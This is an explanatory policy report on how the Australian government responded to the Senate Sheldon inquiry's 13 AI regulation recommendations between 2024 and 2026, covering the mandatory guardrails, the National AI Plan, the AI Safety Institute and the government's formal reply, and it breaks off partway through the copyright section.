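# What became of the Sheldon inquiry's AI recommendations in Australia, 2024 to 2026

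## What the inquiry recommended in November 2024

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate that examined how Australia should use and regulate AI. It is known as the Sheldon inquiry after its chair, Tony Sheldon, a senator for New South Wales from the governing Labor Party. Its final report made 13 recommendations. The first was to pass a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, meaning uses that can seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

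The Senate set up the committee on 26 March 2024. Its terms of reference, listed in the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background* (2024), covered recent trends in AI, risks such as bias and error, overseas regulation, beneficial uses, the growth of a responsible local industry, threats to democracy, and environmental effects. When it reported, the committee's six members were Sheldon and Lisa Darmanin of Labor, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the conservative opposition Coalition, David Shoebridge of the Greens, who was deputy chair, and David Pocock, an independent. The full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), mistakenly lists Reynolds under Labor. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between May and September. In October it issued an interim report on AI and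 elections.

Outlets disagree about the date of the final report, but 26 November is better supported. The Senate had set that day, a Tuesday, as the deadline, and both AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* and Brookes's *Senate calls for sweeping AI Act after clash with tech giants* date the release to the Tuesday night. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) gives 27 November as the tabling date, which a late-evening release would explain.

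### The guardrails paper of September 2024

By the time the committee reported, the government had already put its own proposal out for comment. In January 2024, after a public consultation, it conceded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI before they occurred. In September Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, which would place binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The public had four weeks to respond, until 4 October, according to his media release, the Australian Government's *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024). Husic issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day as the paper so that businesses could start preparing before any duty became binding.

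The ten guardrails dealt mainly with testing, transparency and accountability. Developers and deployers would have to test a system against suitable performance measures, both during development and in use. They would have to tell end users, other firms in the supply chain and the authorities how they had built the system and were using it. They would also have to show who governed the system and managed its risks.

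The government proposed a set of principles for deciding which uses of AI were high risk. An assessor would consider possible harm to a person's rights, to their physical or mental health or safety, to groups, and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. They would also weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. The committee's chapter *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* repeats some of the paper's workplace examples. Software that scans CVs to assess whether applicants suit a job could count as high risk, and so could a rostering system that ignores an employee's caring duties. A system that fills in payroll data from attendance records probably would not. The government also asked whether a fixed list of uses would work better than principles, and how the principles should apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which people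 can use for many different purposes.

The paper had three options for turning the guardrails into law:

1. Add them to existing laws, one regulatory area at a time.
2. Pass a framework law, and amend existing laws to fit it.
3. Pass a whole-of-economy law, a single AI Act covering every sector.

### Recommendations 1 to 3: an AI Act

In Recommendation 1 of its *Final report* (2024), the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence called for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" to cover high-risk uses, and named Option 3 as the model.

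The reasons are in the report's second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. The committee rejected Option 1 outright because it thought that adapting each existing regime separately would produce siloed, inconsistent rules and make the present gaps worse. The government's guardrails paper had described some of those gaps. Many statutes assume that a human acts and decides, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A person seeking redress may also need information about the system that only its developer holds.

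The choice between Options 2 and 3 was closer. The committee saw merit in both and accepted that Parliament would have to amend some existing laws in any case, including workplace law. It preferred a single Act for two practical reasons. Reforming one area at a time could leave gaps in rights and protections, and because the technology changes quickly, Parliament might have to keep revising many separate statutes. Both reasons are stronger arguments against Option 1 than against Option 2, since a framework law would also have set common rules, and the committee did not explain why a framework would fall short. It acknowledged that a standalone Act might duplicate existing duties and asked the government to limit the duplication.

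The committee also cited consistency with other countries, naming the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including Colorado. This reason was weaker than it looks because, according to the committee's own survey, the EU's AI Act had commenced in August 2024, but Canada's bill was still before its House of Commons, the new British government had only announced that it meant to legislate, and US federal policy rested on an executive order.

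In Recommendation 2, the committee proposed defining high risk through principles and a non-exhaustive list of named uses. A list alone could be too prescriptive and miss dangerous uses as the technology changed, while principles alone could leave businesses unsure whether the law covered them. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia both supported combining the two.

Recommendation 3 was that this list should explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models. These models would be high risk whatever their use, whereas the rest of the scheme based duties on what someone does with an AI system. Their developers would face stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability than most other developers.

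Much of the committee's case for this rested on the companies' market power, their scraping of personal information, their use of copyrighted work, their record of resisting regulation, and their evasiveness at its hearings. The committee had asked Google which of 28 named products supplied user data for AI training. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages in Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee also cited a Stanford University transparency index, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

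Some of the companies had objected that compliance would be burdensome. The committee answered that any firm that could afford to develop such a model could afford to comply with the law. That is a fair reply for the largest firms, but it barely addresses smaller developers. When the committee explained Recommendation 3, it mentioned the breadth and scale of the models' applications. It noted elsewhere in the chapter that the most capable models might help someone design chemical weapons, but it did not base its case for the recommendation on catastrophic misuse.

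### The other ten recommendations

**Industry and infrastructure (4 and 13).** In recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to keep increasing its financial and non-financial support for sovereign AI capability, meaning the country's ability to use and manage AI without depending on foreign suppliers. It wanted the support to focus on First Nations perspectives and areas where Australia already had a comparative advantage. In *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the committee advised against a government-backed general-purpose model. It had heard that the computing cluster for a model on the scale of ChatGPT might cost close to $1 billion, against about $100 million for adapting someone else's model to Australian data, and that a local model could fail commercially. It preferred smaller, specialised models and applications built on top of foreign ones. In recommendation 13,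 which followed a discussion of the energy and water that data centres consume, the committee called for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to ensure that AI infrastructure grew sustainably and in the national interest.

**Work (5 to 7).** The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to clearly cover any use that affects the rights of people at work (Recommendation 5). Employers have more bargaining power than workers and know more about how an AI system shapes the job. The committee was also unhappy with the payroll example in the guardrails paper, because an error in automated payroll can leave someone without wages. It recommended extending work health and safety law to the risks of AI in the workplace (Recommendation 6). That law already requires employers to find and reduce risks and to consult staff, and lets workers stop work when danger is serious and imminent. The committee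 also called for thorough consultation with workers, employers and their organisations on any further rules (Recommendation 7). It said it had run out of time to properly examine job losses, surveillance and management by algorithm, and a House of Representatives committee was already looking at them.

**Copyright (8 to 10).** Recommendation 8 asked the government to keep consulting creators, through its existing Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group, on what the committee called the "unprecedented theft" of their work. Recommendation 9 was the only one of the three to call for a firm duty. It said developers should have to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and license and pay for them. Recommendation 10 asked for urgent consultation on a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output that draws on their material. The committee thought that training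 on copyrighted works without permission was likely to breach Australian law. Some developers and production companies had asked for an exemption, arguing that strict copyright rules would hold back AI development in Australia. The committee did not support one, and pointed out that Google had defended secrecy about its training data partly by citing the need to protect intellectual property.

**Automated decision-making (11 and 12).** These recommendations concerned computer systems that make, or largely make, decisions about people. Recommendation 11 was to carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions. One of them would let people request meaningful information about how an organisation had reached a largely automated decision with serious consequences for them. Recommendation 12 took up two proposals of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful government scheme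 that used automated calculations to claim false debts from welfare recipients. The proposals were to create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor those decisions.

### The Coalition dissent

In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted much of the committee's account of the danger but disagreed about the remedy. They described serious threats to privacy, intellectual property and national security, and called the government's inaction a disgrace. But they argued that an AI Act would inevitably hold back private-sector productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero. Since company, privacy and consumer law already applied to many uses of AI, they wanted Parliament to amend those laws first and turn to an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments could not close. The Financial Services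 Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the Digital Industry Group had all given evidence in favour of working through existing law.

The argument puts the burden of proof on those who want a new statute, and the committee's comparison of Options 2 and 3 did not fully meet it. But McGrath and Reynolds did not answer the worry about fragmentation or show how amendments would deal with laws that presume a human decision-maker. They also left out the voluntary standard and the guardrails paper when they said the government had done "absolutely nothing" since January.

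| Recommendation | Position of the Coalition members |
|---|---|
| 1. Whole-of-economy AI law | Not opposed in principle; last resort only |
| 2. Principles plus a list | List redundant if the principles are robust |
| 3. General-purpose models on the list | Same objection |
| 4. Sovereign AI capability | Noted its importance |
| 5. Workplace uses as high risk | Opposed |
| 6. Work health and safety law | Supported, for genuine health and safety risks |
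| 7. Consultation on AI at work | Supported, without new duties on firms to consult |
| 8. Consultation with creators | Opposed breaches of copyright; no stated view on the consultation |
| 9. Disclosure and payment for training data | Called on developers to be open; did not endorse a legal duty |
| 10. Payment for AI output | Supported further consultation |
| 11. Privacy Act proposals | Reserved until a government consultation ended |
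| 12. Robodebt proposals | Noted the same consultation; wanted consistency with the guardrails |
| 13. AI infrastructure | Supported |

McGrath and Reynolds rejected only Recommendation 5 outright. They said that treating every use of AI by people at work as high risk would add red tape and dilute the rules for cases that warranted them. The committee had asked for something narrower, covering uses that affect workers' rights, though its remarks on payroll suggest it would have interpreted that phrase broadly.

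### The Greens, Pocock and a safety institute

The other two parties to the report wanted more than the chair had proposed. The Australian Greens were disappointed that the committee had recommended no overall strategy, and thought that the focus on high-risk AI neglected everyday uses. Shoebridge made four further recommendations for them:

- consultation on a national AI strategy
- guidance to stop companies from using old contracts to claim performers' voices, likenesses or works for AI
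- a rule that automated decisions go ahead without human intervention only where the people concerned would be better off
- a plan for the environmental effects of data centres.

They did not ask for a safety institute.

In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) backed all 13 recommendations but wanted the government to "go further, faster". He called for a bill for the guardrails in the next sitting period, a ban on AI in electoral material before the next election, and a bill to strengthen copyright. He also asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget, drawing on evidence from Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, a group concerned with severe AI risks. Sadler had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre worked on adoption, which competes with safety, and that Australia needed an institute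 like Britain's to study the next generation of AI models.

Pocock had already raised the matter in August, when Medianet (2024) carried a release reporting his concern that Husic was creating temporary expert groups but no permanent institute. Yet in May, Australia had joined a declaration in Seoul whose participants promised to create or expand such bodies. The committee noted in its second chapter that several witnesses supported the idea, but did not include it in any of its 13 recommendations.

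### First reactions

Sheldon presented the report as a response to the technology companies, saying in a statement quoted by AAP, "These tech giants aren't pioneers, they're pirates." The Copyright Agency (2024), which manages licences for publishers, writers and artists, welcomed the copyright recommendations, and the Australian Society of Authors' *ASA welcomes Senate report AI recommendations* (2024) praised the call for transparency and fair pay. The Australian Writers' Guild, which represents screen and stage writers, overstated the legal finding in its *Australian Writers Guild welcomes select committee recommendations on AI*. The Guild said the committee had labelled the taking of creative work unlawful, but the committee had written that if this was not already unlawful, it should be.

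The Finance Sector Union endorsed the proposed AI law and the recommendation to consult workers, for which it had lobbied. FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* quotes the union calling the report "a major step towards proper AI regulation".

Technology companies and business groups raised their objections before the committee reported, so they were responding to the idea rather than the final text. The Digital Industry Group, a technology industry association, urged the government to clarify and strengthen existing law before writing any new law for AI. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape where an industry already had its own rules. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry pointed to Europe, where the AI Act overlaps with data protection law and could leave businesses with duplicate requirements. The Tech Council, however, supported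 principles with a list of examples, an approach the committee went on to recommend.

The recommendations did not bind the government. A Senate committee can inquire and advise, but ministers decide whether to draft a government bill, and both houses must pass it. The Senate does expect the government to respond within three months of a report's tabling. The Australian Senate's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports* sets out this practice, which dates back to a 1973 resolution. The response to the Sheldon inquiry was therefore due in late February 2025, but the Australian Government (2026) tabled it on 1 April 2026.

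## From proposed guardrails to existing laws in 2025

Public comment on the mandatory guardrails closed on 4 October 2024, more than seven weeks before the Sheldon inquiry reported. In January 2025 Husic said the government's work was in "the final stages". He was still the minister when Riley reported, in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, that the government had paused the plan. Riley attributed the pause to the new Trump administration's move in the opposite direction.

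Labor won the election in May 2025, but Husic lost his post in a deal between party factions. His term ended on 12 May, according to the industry department's archive note on his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*. Labor senator Tim Ayres took over industry and science. The legal scholar Fraser (2026) wrote in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the guardrails process "evaporated" with the change of minister. Husic had been the guardrails' main advocate, but if Riley was right, the work had stalled before Ayres arrived.

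In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, commissioned *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) from the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on the economy. He asked for reforms that would raise productivity. In its interim report of August 2025, the commission recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails and introduce AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort". It also estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade, as reported in Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

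Later that month, Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) relayed reports that ministers were preparing to abandon a dedicated AI law and that Labor MPs were split. Unions pressed for an AI Act at the government's productivity roundtable the same week, but the participants did not settle the question. Chalmers promised another review of whether AI needed new laws or existing ones could cover it, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. In mid-September Ayres (2025), in *Aussie! Aussie! Aussie! AI! AI! AI!*, told a technology conference that seizing the opportunities of AI was "not just a matter of ruling out thickets of regulation", apparently taking it for granted that these would be ruled out.

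### The Productivity Commission's objections

The commission completed its final report on 10 December 2025. Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* gives the release date as 19 December. The National AI Plan came out on 2 December, so only the interim report could have influenced it.

In its final report, the Productivity Commission set two conditions for any AI-specific rule. The government should first find that it could not adapt existing frameworks well enough, and then that technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tool a person uses, were not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough. The commission objected to making the guardrails binding but not to using them as voluntary guidance, which it thought would be especially useful to small businesses without formal risk procedures.

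The commission complained that the proposal covered every high-risk use without accounting for what existing law, or new technology-neutral law, might do. That is only partly fair, because the September 2024 paper had described gaps in existing law, and one of its three options worked entirely through existing statutes. But the government had not finished the detailed reviews, or "gap analyses", that the commission wanted each responsible agency to carry out. The commission's model for these was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. That review found the agency's legislation largely appropriate for AI, though terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need amending.

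The commission also objected to treating all general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as high risk, since this could capture common tools like ChatGPT and Claude. The Sheldon inquiry had recommended covering such models in Recommendation 3, so the two bodies disagreed about the aim as well as the drafting.

The commission's remaining objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, and so did not directly prevent harm. It also said they would duplicate existing requirements, such as those for medical devices. Duplication is a real drawback, but the complaint about processes is weaker, because the medical device rules that the commission considered adequate contain similar requirements.

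The commission's survey of other countries also weakened the Sheldon committee's argument that an AI Act would bring Australia into line with them. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the combined GDP of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, while those with no AI-specific law produced 49%. The Canadian bill that the committee had cited had lapsed before Canada's 2025 election.

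Businesses and industry groups generally wanted the government to delay binding rules until the gap analyses were complete, including the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retailer Wesfarmers. The Tech Council had earlier supported the Sheldon committee's preferred way of defining high risk, but that position concerned how to draft a law rather than when to pass it. Larger organisations said they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. If so, most of the new burden from a mandate would have fallen on smaller firms.

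Those who disagreed included the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the United Workers Union, the media workers' union and Good Ancestors, whose chief executive had argued for a safety institute before the Senate committee. Many who disagreed said AI was developing too fast for the public to wait for dedicated legislation.

Some organisations accepted most of the commission's reasoning but not its call to pause the guardrails. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia supported gap analyses and opposed a comprehensive AI Act, but wanted work on the guardrails to continue because the technology was changing so quickly. In *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report*, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a shorter review of the areas of greatest risk, which it thought could run in parallel with the guardrails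 process. The commission replied that nobody could say how the guardrails would fit with other regulation until the reviews were done.

That reply does not fully answer the Gradient Institute, a non-profit AI research body, which argued that the pause rested on the assumption that waiting was safe, and that the commission had not distinguished advanced AI from other kinds. Reviewing existing statutes one use at a time is a good way to find problems with familiar applications, but it is less likely to catch risks that come from a model's general capabilities.

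### The National AI Plan

The government set out its regulatory approach in one chapter of the Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It described Australia's legal frameworks as strong and largely technology-neutral, and said that they would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The main areas were:

- **Consumer law.** A Treasury review had found that people buying AI products had the same protections as people buying anything else. The government would consult the states on minor clarifications and make them "when appropriate".
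- **Online safety and criminal law.** Enforceable industry codes applied under the Online Safety Act 2021, and Parliament had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. The government was considering restrictions on "nudify" apps.
- **Health.** The health department was reviewing the rules for AI in healthcare, alongside the Therapeutic Goods Administration's work on medical device software.
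- **Privacy and copyright.** The Attorney-General was working on a modernised Privacy Act, and the government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining.
- **Business liability.** The government acknowledged that firms were often unsure who would be liable when they used AI. It promised to clarify how workplace, consumer, product liability and competition laws applied.

Regulators would look for harms in their own sectors and report any gaps in the law to the new Australian AI Safety Institute. The institute would share technical advice across government, and ministers and agencies would decide whether to change guidance, enforcement or legislation. The government said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. It set no timetable for finding gaps, gave no common test for what counted as one, and did not commit to publishing them.

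The commission advised completing the gap analyses before deciding on AI-specific law, including the guardrails, but the government chose its approach before some of those analyses had begun.

The regulation chapter did not mention the mandatory guardrails or a dedicated Act. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* says the Plan "confirms there will be no standalone AI Act", but the chapter contains no such statement. Ayres's television comments that day are clearer evidence. When interviewers put it to him that he had dropped the idea, he defended the choice. The guardrails survived in voluntary form. The Plan promoted six "essential practices" for organisations adopting AI, which the government had condensed from the ten guardrails in its voluntary standard.

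### The government's reasons and its critics

In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ferguson asked Ayres why he no longer wanted European-style controls, and he called the new approach "the safest option for Australia". When she pointed out that the government used to think otherwise, he answered that it had worked through "a process" and that the technology was evolving. He did not say what had been wrong with the government's admission in January 2024 that existing laws fell short.

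Ayres gave a fuller argument in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, saying that a giant "omnibus" law would blur the responsibilities of regulators who already dealt with matters such as financial scams. This is a reasonable objection to an Act that hands everything to one new agency, but it has less force against the Sheldon committee's proposal for common duties for high-risk uses, which did not require existing regulators to give up their work.

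Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, relied more on an argument about speed. He said in Ayres's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* that any rules written today would be out of date within six or twelve months. In *AI Safety Forum*, in July 2026, he described relying on existing regulators as "not fewer rules" but "faster rules". The committee had proposed broad principles partly to address the problem of rules going out of date. The existing laws are also much older than any new Act would be. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner now at the Human Technology Institute, told ABC News (2026) that Australian privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and largely predated the internet. Fraser's chronology also casts doubt on the claim of speed. The government had promised consultation on a second round of privacy reform in 2024, and it was still pending in July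 2026.

Civil society groups mostly attacked the Plan for leaving people unprotected until harm occurred. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed its ambitions for stronger regulators, privacy reform and worker participation, but called them aspirations and accused the government of giving in to big technology companies. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA condemns Government's opportunity first AI plan* asked for a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision on the guardrails "a major reversal".

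On liability, researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, told the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains were so complex and opaque that existing laws were extremely difficult to apply. They wanted an overarching statute to make those laws workable. The Commission accepted that responsibility could be unclear between developer, deployer and user, and that a model's opacity could make causation harder to prove. But it thought the proposed guardrails were too rigid, unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. Both sides accepted that the law needed work, but they disagreed about whether people should have some general protection in the meantime. The researchers have the stronger argument on this point, given how slowly the reviews were moving.

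Explaining the change, Husic told ABC News in June 2026, "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump." He said Trump and Elon Musk had already attacked Australia's social media laws, and ministers did not want another fight. Ayres said the decision had nothing to do with the Trump administration, and cited the law restricting under-16s' access to social media as proof that the government would regulate large technology companies.

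Husic ran the policy until May 2025, so he was well placed to know about the pause that Riley reported. His account is weaker evidence about the December decision, because his colleagues made it after he had left the ministry and he was defending his own work. Ayres's example is also inconclusive, because a government that had just had one dispute with Washington might well avoid a second. The government also reported in the Plan that it had agreed to develop a technology deal with the United States that would cover AI investment, which is consistent with Husic's account but does not confirm it.

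That the commission influenced the government is also an inference, though a safer one. The commission recommended a pause four months before the Plan, and the government then went further in the same direction. Ayres did not cite the commission in either interview. He also denied on Sky News that fear of deterring investors was the main reason, although his September speech had linked heavy regulation to lost investment.

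### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton had announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the Plan. Their release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, gave it the tasks of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information, advising where laws might need updating and coordinating the government's response. Charlton presented it as fulfilling the commitment Australia had made in Seoul in May 2024. Neither minister mentioned the Sheldon inquiry or Pocock's call for such a body.

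The announcement left some doubt about the institute's powers. The ministers promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", and Dudley-Nicholson, in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, took this to mean that the institute would stop businesses from breaking the rules. Microsoft and the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the institute. A week later, Ferguson asked Ayres twice whether it would have powers of its own. Ayres said, "Right now it's going to advise," and that departments and regulators were responsible for acting.

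The AI Safety Institute's budget is $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Press reports give slightly different totals. The four-year sum averages about $7.5 million a year. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared the institute's funding with about $11 million a year for Singapore's institute and $50 million over five years for Canada's. Britain allocated about $460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review. The independent MP Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, proposed $100 million a year. Calls for more funding had not led to an increase by late July 2026, when Fraser still gave the original total and argued that it could not cover everything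 the government expected of the institute.

The institute also started later than planned. Ayres had promised it would be running early in 2026. ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy, a philosopher who leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, began as its first general manager in May. That month Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. Charlton declared the institute operational in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* on 2 June, the date given in Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

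Five weeks later Charlton said that it was already testing frontier models with technical partners, though he named neither the models nor any results. Its staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. He also described two research projects:

- With the Gradient Institute, it was developing a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents deal with one another. False information or malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next, for example, even when no single organisation has done anything wrong.
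- With CSIRO, the national science agency, it was studying how people can oversee and check highly capable systems. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists international testing exercises on how models work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. It credits these exercises to Australia rather than to the institute, so some may predate the institute. The institute works with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding, and none of its published functions lets it force a company to provide a model or fix a fault.

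The institute could therefore do little for Recommendation 1. It can tell ministers that a law is needed, but it cannot create duties for companies or give an injured person a remedy. For Recommendation 2, its monitoring could supply evidence about which uses are dangerous, but Australia would still have no legal definition of high risk, and no extra obligations would follow if the institute classed a use as high-risk.

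The institute came closest to Recommendation 3, because it tests the general-purpose models that the committee most wanted to regulate. But the committee had wanted binding duties on the developers themselves. Charlton told the July forum that unaligned AI should be kept out of critical infrastructure, just as aircraft are not allowed to fly without airworthiness certification. The institute does not issue any such certification for AI. The government later proposed a separate enforcement body, as reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

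## The government's formal reply in April 2026

The government tabled its reply to the Sheldon inquiry in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee's final report. The Senate expects a reply within three months, so it was about 13 months late. The government had already decided in the National AI Plan to rely on existing laws, and it organised the overview of its reply around the Plan's three goals.

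The Australian Government grouped the committee's recommendations under seven themes instead of taking them one at a time and marking each as accepted, noted or rejected, as governments often do. The themes were data centres, AI capability and adoption, safety and regulation, workers, copyright, automated decision-making, and elections. Under each theme, the government listed the relevant recommendations and then described what ministers and agencies were doing in that area. Some recommendations appear under two themes. Recommendation 5, on AI at work, appears under both the safety theme and the workers theme, and the government neither accepted nor rejected it in either place.

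This format makes it hard to tell whether the government agreed with a recommendation or was only describing related work. For example, the committee's Recommendation 12 was to carry out two of the Robodebt royal commission's proposals on automated decisions. The government said it had accepted those two proposals, but it did not say it accepted Recommendation 12. It also did not credit the inquiry with prompting any of the measures it described.

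The government dealt with the extra recommendations from the Greens and Pocock in the same way. It did not respond to the Coalition dissent, noting that McGrath and Reynolds had commented on the committee's recommendations without offering alternatives. On elections, the subject of the interim report, it pointed to a 2024 bill that would have required labels on digitally altered campaign material. It deferred any further change until a parliamentary committee had finished reviewing the 2025 election.

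The reply attracted little public notice. The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), posted the same day, consists of the reply's passage on copyright and extracts from the committee's report, without comment. Sheldon and the unions that had welcomed his report do not seem to have responded publicly.

### The 13 outcomes

The government gave no verdicts on the recommendations, so the outcomes below are based on what it had done by December 2026. "Under way" means work had begun but the government had not finished it or made a final decision.

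| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 | Main origin of any action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole-of-economy AI law | Not met; government plans a narrower law for frontier AI companies | Change of policy in 2026 |
| 2. Principles plus a list | Not met; no legal definition of high risk | None |
| 3. General-purpose models on the list | Not met; planned duties cover frontier AI companies only | Change of policy in 2026 |
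| 4. Sovereign AI capability | Partly met; support continued, with little on First Nations perspectives | Mostly older programs |
| 5. Workplace uses as high risk | Not met | None |
| 6. Work health and safety law | Under way | General review of safety laws |
| 7. Consultation on AI at work | Under way | Existing workplace council; National AI Plan |
| 8. Consultation with creators | Met | Reference group older than the report |
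| 9. Disclosure and payment for training data | Not met; no duty to disclose | None |
| 10. Payment for AI output | Under way; wider talks on paying creators | Reference group; July 2026 promise |
| 11. Privacy Act proposals | Partly met; notices, but no right to an explanation | Privacy Act review of 2022 |
| 12. Robodebt proposals | Under way; no sign of a monitoring body | Robodebt royal commission |
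| 13. AI infrastructure | Under way; mandatory duties planned | Talks with the states; July 2026 standards |

### Recommendations 1 to 3

The government answered the three recommendations on an AI Act by restating the National AI Plan's position that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It also called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential, but evidently meant many laws working together.

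The government did not discuss the committee's reasons for preferring a single Act. It did not define "high risk" or say whether developers of general-purpose models should have stricter duties than others. The closest it came to addressing Recommendation 3 was noting that the AI Safety Institute would test frontier models.

This amounts to a rejection of Recommendation 1, which the government had in effect already turned down in December. Recommendations 2 and 3 concerned the contents of the Act proposed in Recommendation 1, so they had no legal effect without it. The government could still have published a list of high-risk uses as guidance for regulators, which would have kept part of the committee's scheme at little cost to business. It gave no reason for not doing so.

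In its reply, the government did promise to legislate a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. A bill had reached the Senate by November 2026, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on it. The committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists risk assessments, age checks and complaint processes among the bill's main provisions. Unlike most of the laws in the reply, this one would require companies to look for harm before it happens, which was the purpose of the mandatory guardrails. But it covers online services, and would not obviously reach an employer's CV-screening software or a lender's credit model. It followed an independent review of the Online Safety Act, and the Sheldon committee had not recommended it.

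### Work

Recommendation 5 lapsed because the government had no definition of high risk to which it could add workplace uses.

The Sheldon committee had left much of this subject to a House of Representatives inquiry. In its March 2026 reply to that inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) argued that workplace law already covered the issues, because employers remain accountable for their decisions and cannot shift liability to an AI system. If a job applicant claims that screening software rejected them because of their race, the employer has to prove that race was not the reason. That rule helps when nobody outside the company can inspect the software, but the applicant must first suspect discrimination, and the rule does not make employers test the software before they use it. The government also said that regulating workplace surveillance was generally a matter for the states and territories.

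On work health and safety (Recommendation 6), the government again said that the law already applied. Businesses must manage risks from intrusive surveillance and intensified work, and the designers and suppliers of products used at work, including software, also have duties. But Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for these laws, was examining the designers' duties to make sure they covered risks from AI, so the government was evidently not certain that they did. It was also reviewing the model safety laws as a whole, including how they deal with AI, and was due to report to ministers in mid-2026. Every jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted the model laws, so changing them depends on state and territory ministers as well as the federal government.

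On 20 July 2026 the government released five priorities for AI consumer safety, including improving AI safety in the workplace. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the list foreshadowed reform, which suggests that the government still had changes to make. The government did not link the safety review to the Sheldon inquiry in either of its replies.

The government went further on consultation (Recommendation 7). The National Workplace Relations Consultative Council, where the government meets employers and unions, set up a working group on AI that also includes academics and technology companies. The employment department was consulting the same groups as it analysed whether workplace laws needed to change. In the National AI Plan, the workplace relations minister had committed to "continuing" such three-way arrangements. That wording implies they did not begin with the Plan, and the government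 did not attribute them to the inquiry.

The government did not treat the matter as urgent. It cited a 2025 study in which Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, estimated that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected the most significant effects on employment to be at least a decade away. The agency based its analysis on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the study was a poor guide to the AI that employers could buy by April 2026.

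In November 2026 a separate joint inquiry of both houses recommended that the government encourage employers to consult their workers before introducing AI tools. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the inquiry had heard that staff often felt management was imposing AI on them. The recommendation would create no legal duty, which is close to the Coalition senators' position in 2024.

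### Copyright

Recommendation 8 was easy to meet, because the committee had asked the government only to keep consulting creators through a body that already existed, the Copyright and AI Reference Group. Between October and December 2025 the Attorney-General's Department asked the group's members about three priorities:

- licensing arrangements that would give AI developers fair and legal ways to use copyright material
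- how copyright law applies to material that people generate with AI
- cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum.

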